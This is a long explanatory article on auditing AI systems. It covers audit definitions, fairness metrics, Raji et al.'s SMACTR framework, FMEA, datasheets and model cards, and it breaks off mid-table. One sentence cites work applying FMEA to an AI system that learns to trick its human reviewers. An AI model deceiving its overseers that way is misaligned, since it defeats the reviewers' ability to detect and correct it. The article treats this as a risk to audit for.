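# Algorithmic Auditing: Checking AI Systems Against Principles and Regulations

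## What an algorithmic audit assesses

An algorithmic audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of how an organisation built and uses it, against criteria set in advance. The auditor then reports a conclusion. Companies run audits before they launch a product, regulators use them to check whether a firm obeys the law, and journalists and academics audit systems without the owners' agreement. The name comes from accounting, but the method owes as much to social science. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts how researchers began testing in the 1960s whether American employers and lenders were following the new civil rights laws.

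An audit has four parts: an object, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. One of Metaxa's studies illustrates all four. The object was a set of chatbots that included ChatGPT and Claude. The criterion was the abortion law of each US state, which Metaxa's group compiled into a data set, including the limits by week of pregnancy and the exceptions for cases such as sexual assault. For evidence, the researchers collected thousands of answers to questions that real people might ask and compared them with the data set, without which they could not have told which answers were wrong. They concluded that the chatbots were right about 78 per cent of the time on average, but that accuracy ranged from 44 per cent for North Dakota, where abortion law is restrictive, to 99 per cent for Vermont, which has few restrictions.

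Published definitions of an audit differ mostly in how much they demand of the auditor. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which set out a five-stage procedure for company audits called SMACTR, starts from a software standard by the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. The standard defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" with the rules that apply to them, which can range from government regulations to a project's own plans and specifications. *Auditing AI* (2026), an MIT Press book by eleven lawyers, policy specialists and computer scientists writing as the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that bear on an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026).

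The IEEE definition requires independence. The book's definition does not, and it widens the criteria so that a company's own claims about its product can serve as the standard. A third definition, from the international standards body ISO, is reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Audit*. It requires "objective evidence" and a modest kind of independence. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit, a condition that an employee can meet.

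### Objects and qualities

An algorithmic audit can assess a system's data, its model, the product in use, or the governance around it. If a hospital uses a model to flag possible tumours on scans, an auditor could check whether the training scans resemble those of the hospital's patients, count the model's mistakes, or study how radiologists respond to a flag at the end of a long shift. The auditor could also examine the hospital's governance, including who approved the tool, who reads the complaints, and who may switch it off.

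A finding about one of these objects does not carry over to the next. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of the audit literature, describes a paper presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma that reports only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real melanomas it catches). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors of the leading AI companies to examine the entire organisation, because a model can do harm inside a company even if no customer ever uses it.

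Auditors examine many qualities of an AI system. They check accuracy by how often the output is right, and bias by whether errors or refusals fall more heavily on some groups than on others. For privacy, they check whether the people in the data agreed to its use, and for security, whether an outsider could steal the model or tamper with it. To assess legality, they go through a statute rule by rule. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the auditing field, adds labour practices and energy use. Auditors also examine documentation, and the other checks may depend on it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call a system auditable only if outsiders can access and trace its data, decisions and processes, and an auditor has little to examine if the developer never recorded them.

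A system can do well on most of this list and still fail on one item. SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960, worked reliably for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results, and they compiled data to prove it. HASTAC's review *Auditing AI* (2026) recounts that when the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential display was the reason American had built the system. The Board later banned such "display bias". An engineer who tested SABRE against American's own specification would have found nothing wrong with it. Raji and colleagues give the similar example of a power plant that produces electricity steadily but pollutes the river, and they conclude that ordinary quality assurance, which aims at performance, cannot replace an ethics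 check. In a textbook audit, the standard is set before the evidence is gathered, but the Board wrote its rule after the rivals had gathered theirs.

### From a principle to a test

Few AI systems face a rule as explicit as the ban on display bias, but many organisations have a statement of principles. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that have issued one, and they concede the common complaint that such statements are vague and not binding. They propose that internal auditors judge products against these principles anyway, because formal standards are lacking. Somebody must then turn each principle into something measurable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, calls this step operationalisation and warns in *Assessing AI* (2025) that doing it clumsily produces numbers with little connection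 to the harm that people worried about.

An audit might check a bank's model against the principle of non-discrimination. The model predicts which borrowers will default, and the bank plans to refuse a loan to anyone the model flags. An auditor runs the model on 2,000 past borrowers whose loans have ended, so the true outcome is known for each. A false positive is a borrower the model flags who repaid, and a false negative is one it does not flag who defaulted.

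The auditor first has to choose which groups to compare. Anti-discrimination law usually provides a list of traits, but checking each trait separately can miss disadvantage among people with a combination of them. Gender Shades, a well-known outside audit of commercial face-analysis software, compared error rates by gender and skin tone together and found the largest gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Comparing only women with men would have understated that gap. Choosing the groups means deciding whose disadvantage counts, and sometimes whoever holds the data makes that decision, because many organisations never recorded the relevant traits.

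Say the auditor settles on two groups of 1,000 borrowers each, and the invented results look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, and the model passed them | 810 | 540 |
| Repaid, but the model flagged them (false positives) | 90 | 60 |
| Defaulted, but the model passed them (false negatives) | 20 | 80 |
| Defaulted, and the model flagged them | 80 | 320 |

The auditor next chooses a metric, and the verdict depends on the choice. If the auditor compares error rates, the model treats the groups alike, since in both it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the people who repaid and misses 20 per cent of those who defaulted. If the auditor compares approvals, group B does worse, since 62 per cent of its members would get a loan, against 83 per cent in group A. If the auditor compares the share of flags that are wrong, group A does worse, since 90 of its 170 flags (53 per cent)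 fell on people who repaid, against 60 of 380 (16 per cent) in group B.

These results cannot be reconciled mathematically while the groups default at different rates. If a model wrongly flags the same share of good borrowers in each group and catches the same share of bad ones, its flags will be correct more often in some groups than in others. The auditor therefore has to judge what the bank owes its applicants. Equal error rates protect applicants who would have repaid, whichever group they belong to. Equal approval rates give weight to a group's access to credit, perhaps because its members are not to blame for the causes of its higher default rate. The auditor also has to consider whom each error harms, since a false positive denies a borrower a loan and a false negative loses the bank money.

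The same kind of choice arose in American kidney transplantation, in a case that HASTAC's review takes from the MIT Press book. A proposed system called LYFT (Life Years from Transplant) would have used statistical predictors to prioritise patients. Audits measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race, and the debate turned to who ought to get the chance of a longer life, which predictive accuracy could not settle.

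Last, the auditor needs a threshold. A common test in American employment is whether one group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of another's. The bank's figure is 62 divided by 83, or 0.75, so the model fails; it would pass with fifty more approvals in group B. (New York City's law on hiring tools requires this kind of figure, the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.) A threshold sets how much inequality is tolerable, and Bogen doubts that the customary cut-offs are always meaningful or deserve the confidence people place in them. Statistical uncertainty adds a further difficulty. In a fair-lending review of the company Upstart, the firm and the outside monitor reached an impasse over whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory model existed, because they disagreed about how to allow for that uncertainty.

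The bank example also shows why the criteria must come first. An auditee that sees the table before it picks the metric can pick error rates and claim to have passed. Bogen therefore asks evaluators to define the acceptable range of results before they run the test. Some principles cannot be assessed this way. Diakopoulos points out that certain effects on society only become visible over a long period, so a single round of measurement will miss them. Other criteria require a different kind of check, such as whether a developer has kept the technical records that the law requires.

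### Audit, evaluation, impact assessment and assurance

People in the field use these four terms loosely, and Bogen fears they are losing their meaning. An evaluation, in the most common sense, measures how a system behaves. It doesn't require a standard or an outside judge. A benchmark score is an evaluation, and it becomes evidence in an audit once someone has decided what score is good enough. Diakopoulos focuses on who does the checking, and suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better name when a product team examines its own product.

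Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, describes an impact assessment as a way to anticipate a system's effects on matters such as the environment, equality and human rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) treats an audit as external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use, which may form one part of an impact assessment. Other writers ignore this distinction. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents an "audit method" that rates AI projects for their contribution to sustainability and the public interest, more to inform public debate than to establish compliance. The ambiguity is harmless in a research paper but has consequences in a statute because, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* observes, "audit" in a law may mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review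 by outsiders with access to the data.

Authors disagree most openly about how auditing relates to assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their account, an audit concerns what a system produces, while assurance also covers how people made it. They place audits mainly after deployment and assurance throughout a system's life, and they see audits as punitive and assurance as meant to help the makers improve. The British government instead treats auditing as part of assurance. DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating a system's trustworthiness, and lists bias audits and compliance audits among the ways to do it. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession.

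Kim and colleagues grant that an audit can be a major element of assurance, which narrows the gap between the two views. They still disagree about whether examining a development process counts as auditing. The IEEE definition implies that it does, since it covers "products and processes", and so does the procedure of Raji and colleagues, which runs from the start of development to the end. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that others use the word this way. Assurance is most simply understood as the purpose of an audit, which is to give someone who relies on a system justified confidence that it meets stated criteria. An audit is one way to provide that confidence, but a bad audit can fail to do so.

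### Auditors, timing and access

In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or deploys the system has its own staff examine it. In a commissioned audit, the auditee chooses and pays an outside firm or expert. An independent audit comes from a body whose mandate and budget do not depend on the auditee, such as a public audit office or a regulator. University researchers such as Metaxa's group also choose their own targets, but they seldom have legal power to demand documents.

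The older terms first-, second- and third-party audit fit these types poorly. ISO calls internal audits first-party and external audits second- or third-party. Kim and colleagues define a third party as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which is a much looser test than financial independence. *Outsider Oversight*, by contrast, classes an audit as internal if the targeted company commissions, pays for and controls it. Someone reading about a "third-party audit" therefore still has to find out who picked the auditor. Bogen would also ask whether the company decided which systems the auditor could examine, what the auditor could ask, and which findings anyone would see.

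Before deployment, an auditor can still stop a launch or force a redesign, but has to guess how people will use the product. After deployment, the auditor can examine a record of real behaviour, but Raji and colleagues object that the system may already have hurt someone by then. An audit after launch may follow an incident, recur on a schedule or run continuously. There is a good case for repeating audits, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds.

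What an audit can assess also depends on the auditor's access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Metaxa's abortion study used this kind of access, so it could show that the chatbots did worse on North Dakota than on Vermont, but not what in their training caused the difference. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its parameters and code. Diakopoulos gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. An auditor who has the model's parameters can train it a little further and see whether it still refuses. A third kind, which researchers call outside-the-box access, covers the material around the model, including the data that went into it.

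How much access an auditor needs depends on what is being audited. An auditor of a company's governance may learn more from interviews and meeting records than from code. Still, a company under financial audit has to hand over its books, whereas AI auditors, as Metaxa describes them, typically work from outside the company and without its consent.

### What the research literature calls an audit

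Much of the published work on AI audits does not meet the engineers' definition. In a review published in August 2026, Davis and colleagues searched six databases, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about what they call system integration audits. These audits cover how the parts of a system work together, and with the people and software around them, instead of the model alone. One of their examples is an audit of whether patient records pick up formatting errors on the way into a diagnostic model.

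The 58 documents contain more than 28 distinct approaches and claim to assess 33 different qualities, about seven per document and eighteen in one case. Technical performance is the most common, appearing in 69 per cent of documents. Oversight, meaning clear authority to make and overrule decisions, appears in only about 7 per cent, which is surprisingly few for a literature about how systems fit into organisations. Of the documents, 65.5 per cent only conceptualise or propose an audit, and fewer than 5 per cent refer to an established standard or certification. General auditing does have established standards, and ISO published the fourth edition of its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) in May.

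These figures come from English-language, mostly academic writing selected for its focus on integration. They are poor evidence about the audits that consultancies sell or regulators order. The search closed in November 2024, and the share of mere proposals may well have fallen since then.

The finding about auditors is harder to attribute to the sample's age. Most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor, and fewer than half of the documents use the word "auditor". Developers take part in 47 per cent of the audits. Davis and colleagues judge that the work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. They suspect that access is part of the reason, because nearly three quarters of the audits take an internal approach, and developers and managers are the people who can access the data sets and model parameters.

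## The framework of Raji et al. (2020): purpose, scoping, mapping and documents

Insiders' access is also central to Raji and colleagues' case for internal audits. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Deborah Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. When they presented their framework in January 2020, academics and journalists had recently exposed harmful behaviour in several AI products by auditing them from outside. Those audits raised public awareness, but they took place after launch, and the auditors usually had only black-box access because companies often protect training data as a trade secret.

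Many companies had published principles for AI, but their engineers had no established procedure for checking whether a product met them. Developers struggled to foresee harm before a launch, and afterwards they often could not trace a problem to its source. Raji and colleagues call this the accountability gap. They propose to close it with SMACTR, whose five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In the first three stages, auditors establish what a product is for, how it could fail and what documents, or artifacts, the work has produced. They then test the product and advise on the launch.

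### The case for auditing before launch

Raji and colleagues want a dedicated team of employees to audit a product against the company's declared principles during development, when managers can still abandon it if its risks outweigh its benefits. Internal auditors can inspect the training data and question the engineers, which gives them a better chance of finding out why a model performs badly for one group. They can also recommend changes to how the company develops all its products. Raji and colleagues do not want to replace outside auditors, who could later use the documents an internal audit produces.

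Raji et al. admit that audit work is "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think AI development needs to slow down where the stakes are high. Because audits depend on human judgement, people can dismiss an unwelcome finding as the auditor's opinion. Raji et al. argue that a fixed procedure gives the findings more authority. They cite international surveys of tax compliance, in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay in full. The analogy is imperfect, because a tax authority can penalise a company that rejects its findings, while an internal audit team depends on managers to act.

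The argument from access is stronger, but it depends on legal and commercial arrangements that can change. If a law entitled a regulator to see the training data and required a review before launch, an outside body would have much of what Raji and colleagues reserve for insiders. Insiders would still know the product and its makers better, but they would also still work for the company that wrote the principles and hopes to profit from the launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest.

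### Methods from aviation, medicine and finance

Raji and colleagues take most of their tools from industries with a longer history of audits. They take checklists, traceability and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace, where they cite a rate of one accident per two million commercial flights. A checklist reminds designers of important questions and unusual cases. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions so that the checklist doesn't become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor would, for example, ask engineers how they assess ethical risk instead of whether they do. Traceability means being able to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. This is hard in AI because developers may not know where a large data set came from and cannot easily interpret a model's weights.

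Aviation also gives a reason to keep auditing, since small risks add up with use. If a camera has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fault each time it takes a picture, the chance of at least one fault in a million pictures is about 63 per cent. Raji and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a sign that even a very safe industry must keep working on safety.

Raji et al. (2020) take design controls, intended use and the design history file from medical devices. Design controls are procedures that American law requires manufacturers to follow and document as they develop a device. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training presentation by Joseph Tartal of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), illustrates them with a device that has to be portable. The manufacturer turns "portable" into a measurable input, a weight of three pounds plus or minus one, and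 builds a device that weighs 3.2 pounds. In a review, the team learns that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device at sea, so it adds a requirement that the device fit into a standard emergency bag. In verification, the team checks that the device meets these requirements. In validation, it checks that the device suits its intended use by having Coast Guard crews carry it and report back. An AI product such as a smile detector might pass verification by recognising every smile in a set of test photographs, but fail validation because it disappoints customers who do not want to smile.

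Intended use also determines how much control a device needs. A tongue depressor belongs to the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant to the highest. Raji and colleagues apply the same reasoning to algorithms. An algorithm that identifies cats becomes far riskier if a hospital uses it to identify tumours. A device's design history file holds evidence that the manufacturer followed its design controls, along with a risk assessment that the manufacturer must keep up to date. SMACTR has an equivalent file for algorithms, assembled in the final stage.

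The law requires medical device manufacturers to use these methods. According to a study that Tartal cites, adequate design controls might have prevented 44 per cent of voluntary device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. In 1990, Congress authorised the FDA to require such controls. Under rules in force since February 2026, manufacturers must keep a "design and development file" for each type or family of device. Inspectors may now also read manufacturers' internal audit reports, which used to be exempt, according to the FDA's FAQ *Quality Management System Regulation*. An AI company outside medicine that adopts SMACTR voluntarily faces no such inspections.

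The history of financial auditing is a warning about adapting slowly to new technology. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept working by hand, "around the computer". A fraud scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s increased the pressure to audit the accounting systems themselves. Internal financial auditors now typically have unrestricted access to records, staff and outsourced operations, and Raji and colleagues want AI auditors to have similar access to the people who build a product. Many internal auditors also keep a risk register, a list of dangers they compile by asking product teams what could go wrong at each step.

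These methods are not a perfect fit for AI development. Aerospace and medical companies tend to write down their requirements before they build, while AI teams work in quick cycles and may never record the requirements at all. AI models also mix data sources together, so a change to one source can alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, and engineers can hardly isolate the effect of a single improvement. Raji and colleagues therefore ask for explicit documentation of a system's purpose, data and model, which is why their framework requires so many documents.

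### How failure modes and effects analysis works

FMEA is a method for anticipating how a design could fail. According to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the American armed forces set it out in a 1949 procedure, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps. Analysts list each function a system must perform and the ways it could go wrong. For each failure, they identify the effect, the cause and the controls that might reveal it. They then score severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. They use the product, called the risk priority number, to decide which failures to tackle first.

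Two failures of a photo booth, with invented scores, show how this works:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flash does not fire | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| The camera misses some customers' smiles | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |

Staff notice a dead flash at once, but a customer whose smile the camera missed may walk away, so the second failure is much harder to detect. The detection scale is easy to reverse by mistake. Rismani and colleagues describe a score that rises with the likelihood of detection. That would turn the 1 and the 8 into a 10 and a 3, and the flash would rank first, with 160 points against 90 for the missed smile. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) instead scores the lack of detectability, which must be correct if a higher number means a greater risk.

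One weakness of multiplication is that a very rare failure that kills a child (10 × 1 × 5) gets the same 50 points as a fairly common nuisance (2 × 5 × 5). Raji and colleagues do not prescribe this formula. They leave the format open, and in the testing stage they rank risks by combining only likelihood and severity.

In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used FMEA to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products. Rismani and colleagues, including Raji's co-author Andrew Smart, later explained the method to 30 practitioners who work on such risks at six companies. The practitioners welcomed its structure but foresaw trouble with several steps. They could list a product's functions, such as logging food, but not those of a large model, whose internal parts have no clear boundaries. They wanted to know whose interests should count when they scored an effect, those of the company,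 the users or society. One said that it was often impossible to tell whether a future harm was 10 or 90 per cent likely, which would make any likelihood score a guess. A product manager thought the method was so foreign to the company's engineering culture that the company would have to hire a new type of person. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, so they are better evidence of the obstacles to FMEA than of how well it works.

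FMEA also cannot settle whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An FMEA might make it marginally safer but would not address the objection to automating that judgement. SMACTR partly avoids this problem because the auditors conduct an ethical review before the FMEA.

Other researchers have since adapted the method to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds AI agents' failures in planning and action, and organisational causes such as unclear rules on whom to alert. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes a related method in which analysts treat unfairness as a hazard and rank each case by impact and likelihood. They also record the cases they judge to carry no risk, so that others can question the judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*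 (2025) applies FMEA to an AI system that learns to trick its human reviewers. This failure is catastrophic and unlikely, but almost impossible to detect, so a ranking that ignored detection would understate the danger.

### Scoping: what the product is for

Raji and colleagues demonstrate SMACTR on an imaginary consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients. The company's five principles are modelled on the most common ones in a survey of AI guidelines: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (avoiding harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. One of its two clients owns photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers and journalists have studied extensively. The framework applies once a company has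 decided to run an audit. Raji and colleagues don't specify how the company should choose which systems to audit, so it could avoid problems by choosing only harmless ones.

In the scoping stage, the auditors clarify what the product should achieve, whom it might affect and which principles apply. They barely examine the system itself. The product team supplies a product requirements document, which describes what the product has to do, and a statement of the principles guiding its work. The auditors look at the intended uses and at similar products, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.

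The ethical review is meant to determine whether the idea is compatible with the company's principles. Developers build their own assumptions into a system, often without noticing, so Raji and colleagues want a review board with a range of viewpoints, including independent experts and members of marginalised groups. They model the board on those in biomedical research, which protect study participants. They also suggest that reviewers give a preliminary opinion and then consider whether they might come to regret it.

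For the social impact assessment, the auditors identify how the system could help or harm people's lives, health, property, communities and political institutions. They also judge how severe the harms would be where the client will use the system, since the setting can make a harm worse. If the child-abuse tool works badly, a child may die or a family may lose its children. The harm also depends on how the agency uses the tool. Its risk score could be one piece of advice to the person who takes a call, or it could determine which families get a visit. For the photo booth, Company X expects nothing much worse than inconvenience, dissatisfaction and the exclusion of some customers.

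A company in a hurry could conclude from this that the photo booth hardly needs an audit. Much depends on who sits on the review board. An autistic member might see immediately that a camera triggered by smiles will not work for everyone, a problem that Company X describes only in the next stage.

### Mapping: who built it and how it could fail

In the mapping stage, the auditors review what is already in place, find the people whose help they will need and secure their cooperation. They also begin the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), drawing on published research, technical documents and the experience of designers, engineers and managers. They do not run any tests yet, but the analysis will later guide which ones they choose.

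The stakeholder map lists the people involved and what each contributed. At Company X, these are mainly the product and engineering staff on each client project. Auditors use the map to see whom to ask. It also records individual responsibility and helps readers of the final report judge where its information came from. It is less informative about people outside the company. For example, the call screeners who would use the child-abuse tool work for the client, and they may know best how their colleagues would react to a risk score. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers and users of medical AI share the duty to audit.

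The auditors also need a map of the development process, an overview of the engineering and the records of earlier versions. The overview matters most if several models feed into one product. To fill gaps in the records, the auditors interview people close to the development, in a style borrowed from ethnography, the close study of a group in its own surroundings. Raji and colleagues recommend these interviews because decisions that are sensible separately can cause a failure together. For example, one engineer may choose a data set and another the model's architecture without either seeing the combined effect.

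The interviews should also cover what the team's metrics leave out. A decision to accept more false negatives in order to reduce false positives reflects somebody's values, even if nobody has written them down. In the child-abuse tool, false positives can overwhelm the staff and lead to the separation of families that could have recovered. A false negative can leave a child injured or dead. Both errors violate the principle of safety and non-maleficence, so the team cannot use that principle to decide which of them to reduce. An FMEA lists both, but someone still has to decide how severe each one is.

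The FMEA for the photo booth identifies more problems than the scoping stage did. The failures mostly affect people who express emotion differently (some autistic people, for example), customers from cultures with different norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait. A more accurate model would not help all of them, because a camera that detected every smile perfectly would still never photograph a customer who does not smile.

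### Artifact collection: the paper trail

In the artifact collection stage, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should have produced during development and use them to decide which tests are most worthwhile. The auditors themselves produce a design checklist, which lists the documents that must exist before the audit can proceed. A missing document may mean that the team skipped a step. Raji and colleagues recommend two existing formats, datasheets for data and model cards for models. Ideally, the product team completes both as it works.

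In practice, documents may be scattered across teams or missing. The auditors can then require the product team to write the missing ones retrospectively, or write them themselves, but both options weaken the evidence. A team that reconstructs its reasons months later may make them look tidier than they were. An auditor who writes a datasheet ends up assessing their own work, which is hard to reconcile with even ISO's modest standard of independence.

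Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version has seven groups of questions, on a data set's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The data set's creators have to explain, for example, how they obtained consent from the people in the data, how much they paid the workers who collected it, and how the data divide by age and gender. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. They also oppose automating the process, because they want the creators to think about their choices and perhaps change them. Gebru and colleagues do not regard a datasheet as proof of what a data set contains.

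The datasheet that Raji and colleagues sketch for the photo booth illustrates that last point. Company X builds its smile detector with CelebA, a public set of 202,599 images of celebrities' faces. Raji and colleagues report that 58.1 per cent of the faces are female and that 77.8 per cent belong to people aged 45 or under. They also report that 14.2 per cent are lighter-skinned and 85.8 per cent darker-skinned, but they have reversed these two figures. Their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), gives 85.8 per cent lighter and 14.2 per cent darker. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) also reports that light skin tones are over-represented in CelebAMask-HQ, a data set derived from CelebA. The corrected figures are still approximate because, as Merler and colleagues note, "darker" and "lighter" do not mean the same thing in all the data sets they compare.

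In a real audit, an engineer who relied on the printed figures would think that lighter-skinned people were scarce and might add more of them to the training data, making the imbalance worse. The design checklist would not expose the mistake, because the datasheet exists and the entry is complete. Many data sets do not even have a complete entry. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public documentation is fullest on what a data set is for and thinnest on how its creators collected and processed the data, which is where an auditor would look for the causes of bias.

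A model card is a similar document for a trained model, one or two pages long. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) want developers to state who built the model, what it is and is not for, which data they used to train and test it, and how often it errs. They ask for error rates for separate groups and for combinations of groups, and illustrate why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men. Developers also have to update the card with each release. Mitchell and colleagues found that the first version of a system that scores comments for toxicity performed poorly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian",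 and that later versions did better.

Raji and colleagues reuse a model card for the photo booth that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a smile detector trained on CelebA. They use it to identify the risk that someone will mistake a smile for happiness. Mitchell and colleagues had ruled out using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only physical appearance. Other entries on the card also matter for the booth. When the model classified older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, so the camera would photograph some of them before they smiled. It also missed more smiles among men in general, so some would smile and have to wait for their photograph. Mitchell and colleagues intended the model particularly for younger audiences and doubted that it suited a diverse group, which a public photo booth is likely to attract.

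Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and they recommend outside audits as one further check. Errors in these documents now have greater consequences than in 2018. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova observe in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* that companies designed such documents to guide their own development work, but that the documents are becoming central to compliance with laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

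The smile detector's model card contains no results by race or skin type, because no public set of smiling faces had the necessary labels. The corrected datasheet would show Company X that darker-skinned people are scarce in its training data, but not whether the camera works less well for them. To find that out, the auditors would have to test the camera on photographs labelled by skin type.

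## The framework of Raji et al. (2020): testing, the launch decision and limits

By the testing stage, the auditors have ranked the ways the product could fail and gathered its documents, but they have barely used the product itself. They now test whether it complies with the company's principles. Raji and colleagues do not prescribe a standard set of tests, because products and companies differ too much. The auditors start with the failures ranked highest in the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They also review the documents from the previous stage and begin to judge how likely each failure is.

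### Adversarial testing

In computer security, adversarial testing means attacking a system as a hostile outsider would, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Raji and colleagues extend the term to any input an auditor designs to provoke a failure listed in the FMEA. They especially want to find failures that are very unlikely but severe, which an average over ordinary cases could miss.

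For the photo booth, Raji et al. suggest counterfactual examples, in which the auditor changes one feature of an input and keeps the rest the same. An auditor could start with a picture in which the camera detects a smile, add a beard or dim the lighting, and see whether the camera still detects it. An auditor can also use the better-known attack in which a researcher alters pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

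For the child-abuse tool, the auditors would run a varied set of family profiles through the model, then change details that correlate with race or poverty, such as the neighbourhood. If the risk score jumped, the model would probably have learned a biased association. The auditors would also test combinations of traits, then update the FMEA with their findings.

Tests of this kind have exposed real faults. *The medical algorithmic audit*, which adapts SMACTR to health care, cites researchers who tested a model for detecting Covid-19 on chest x-rays. They found that the position of a patient's shoulders and the left and right markers on the film could mislead it.

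But the family profiles would test only the model. At a child-protection hotline, a call screener reads the score and decides what to do, and a sound score can still lead to a bad decision. Davis and colleagues explain that in aerospace, system-level faults require tests of the whole system. AI developers seldom work this way. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system.

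### Results by subgroup

An adversarial test can show that a failure is possible. Auditors have to count errors separately for each group to learn how often the failure happens and to whom. In an invented example, 10,000 people use the photo booths and all of them smile. Most belong to groups that are common in the training data, but 500 belong to a group that is scarce in it.

| | Customers | Missed smiles | Share missed |
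|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,500 | 380 | 4% |
| Smaller group | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

The overall rate of 4.8 per cent is close to the larger group's 4 per cent because that group makes up 95 per cent of the customers. The bottom row alone does not show that the camera fails the smaller group five times as often. Even if the camera missed every smile in the smaller group, the overall rate would be only 8.8 per cent.

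The overall rate would also mislead the engineers about what to repair. Bringing the smaller group's rate down to 4 per cent would prevent 80 missed smiles, while cutting the larger group's rate from 4 to 3 per cent would prevent 95. A team whose managers judged it by the overall rate would choose the second repair, and the gap between the groups would grow from fivefold to nearly sevenfold.

A small random sample might not reveal the problem either. Among 200 customers picked at random, about ten would come from the smaller group, and the camera would have a roughly 11 per cent chance of detecting all ten of their smiles. Auditors who want reliable results for a small group have to seek out more of its members.

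They also have to think of the right groups. *The medical algorithmic audit* describes a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest x-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, but only 0.77 among those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors were already treating, so it was less accurate for the people who most needed a diagnosis. A breakdown by age and sex might not have exposed this. Hospitals do not usually label x-rays by whether a drain is visible, so somebody had to suspect the problem and then label the images.

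### The ethical risk analysis chart

The auditors enter what they have found in an ethical risk analysis chart, which combines how likely a failure is with how severe it would be. They estimate likelihood from the adversarial tests, and severity from earlier work such as the social impact assessment and the interviews. Each risk then receives a rating of high, mid or low. The chart for Company X's two products might include these entries, with invented ratings:

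| Risk | Principle in danger | Likelihood | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booth misses the smaller group's smiles | Justice, fairness and non-discrimination | High | Low | Mid |
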